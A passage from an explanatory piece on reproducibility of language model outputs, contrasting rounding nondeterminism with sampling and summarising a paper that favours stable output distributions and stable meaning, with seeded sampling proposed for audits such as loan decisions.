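These are good reasons not to judge a model by its greedy reply, but they give little reason to keep the rounding differences. Joshi and colleagues separate variation due to rounding from variation due to sampling at the start of their paper, and their four findings concern the lack of sampling. Rounding is also a poor substitute for sampling because it changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. If token A has probability 0.40 and token B has 0.25, a sampler picks B a quarter of the time, but rounding would never make greedy decoding pick it.

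Joshi and colleagues call exact repetition extremely valuable for debugging, for regression tests (which check that an update hasn't broken anything) and for some scientific audits, but they object to making it the default goal. In most uses, they prefer two weaker kinds of stability. One is a stable distribution, in which a model that refuses a request 90% of the time today refuses it about as often tomorrow, even if individual replies differ. The other is stable meaning, in which the decision or advice stays the same even if the wording changes.

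Sampled replies can be reproduced exactly if the kernels are fixed and the tester records the random seeds. An auditor could draw 1,000 replies to the same loan application and publish the seeds so that someone else could reproduce them all. This would show how often the model approves the loan, which a single repeatable reply can't. It currently requires an open-weight model, or a provider willing to fix its kernels and keep the old version of the model running.
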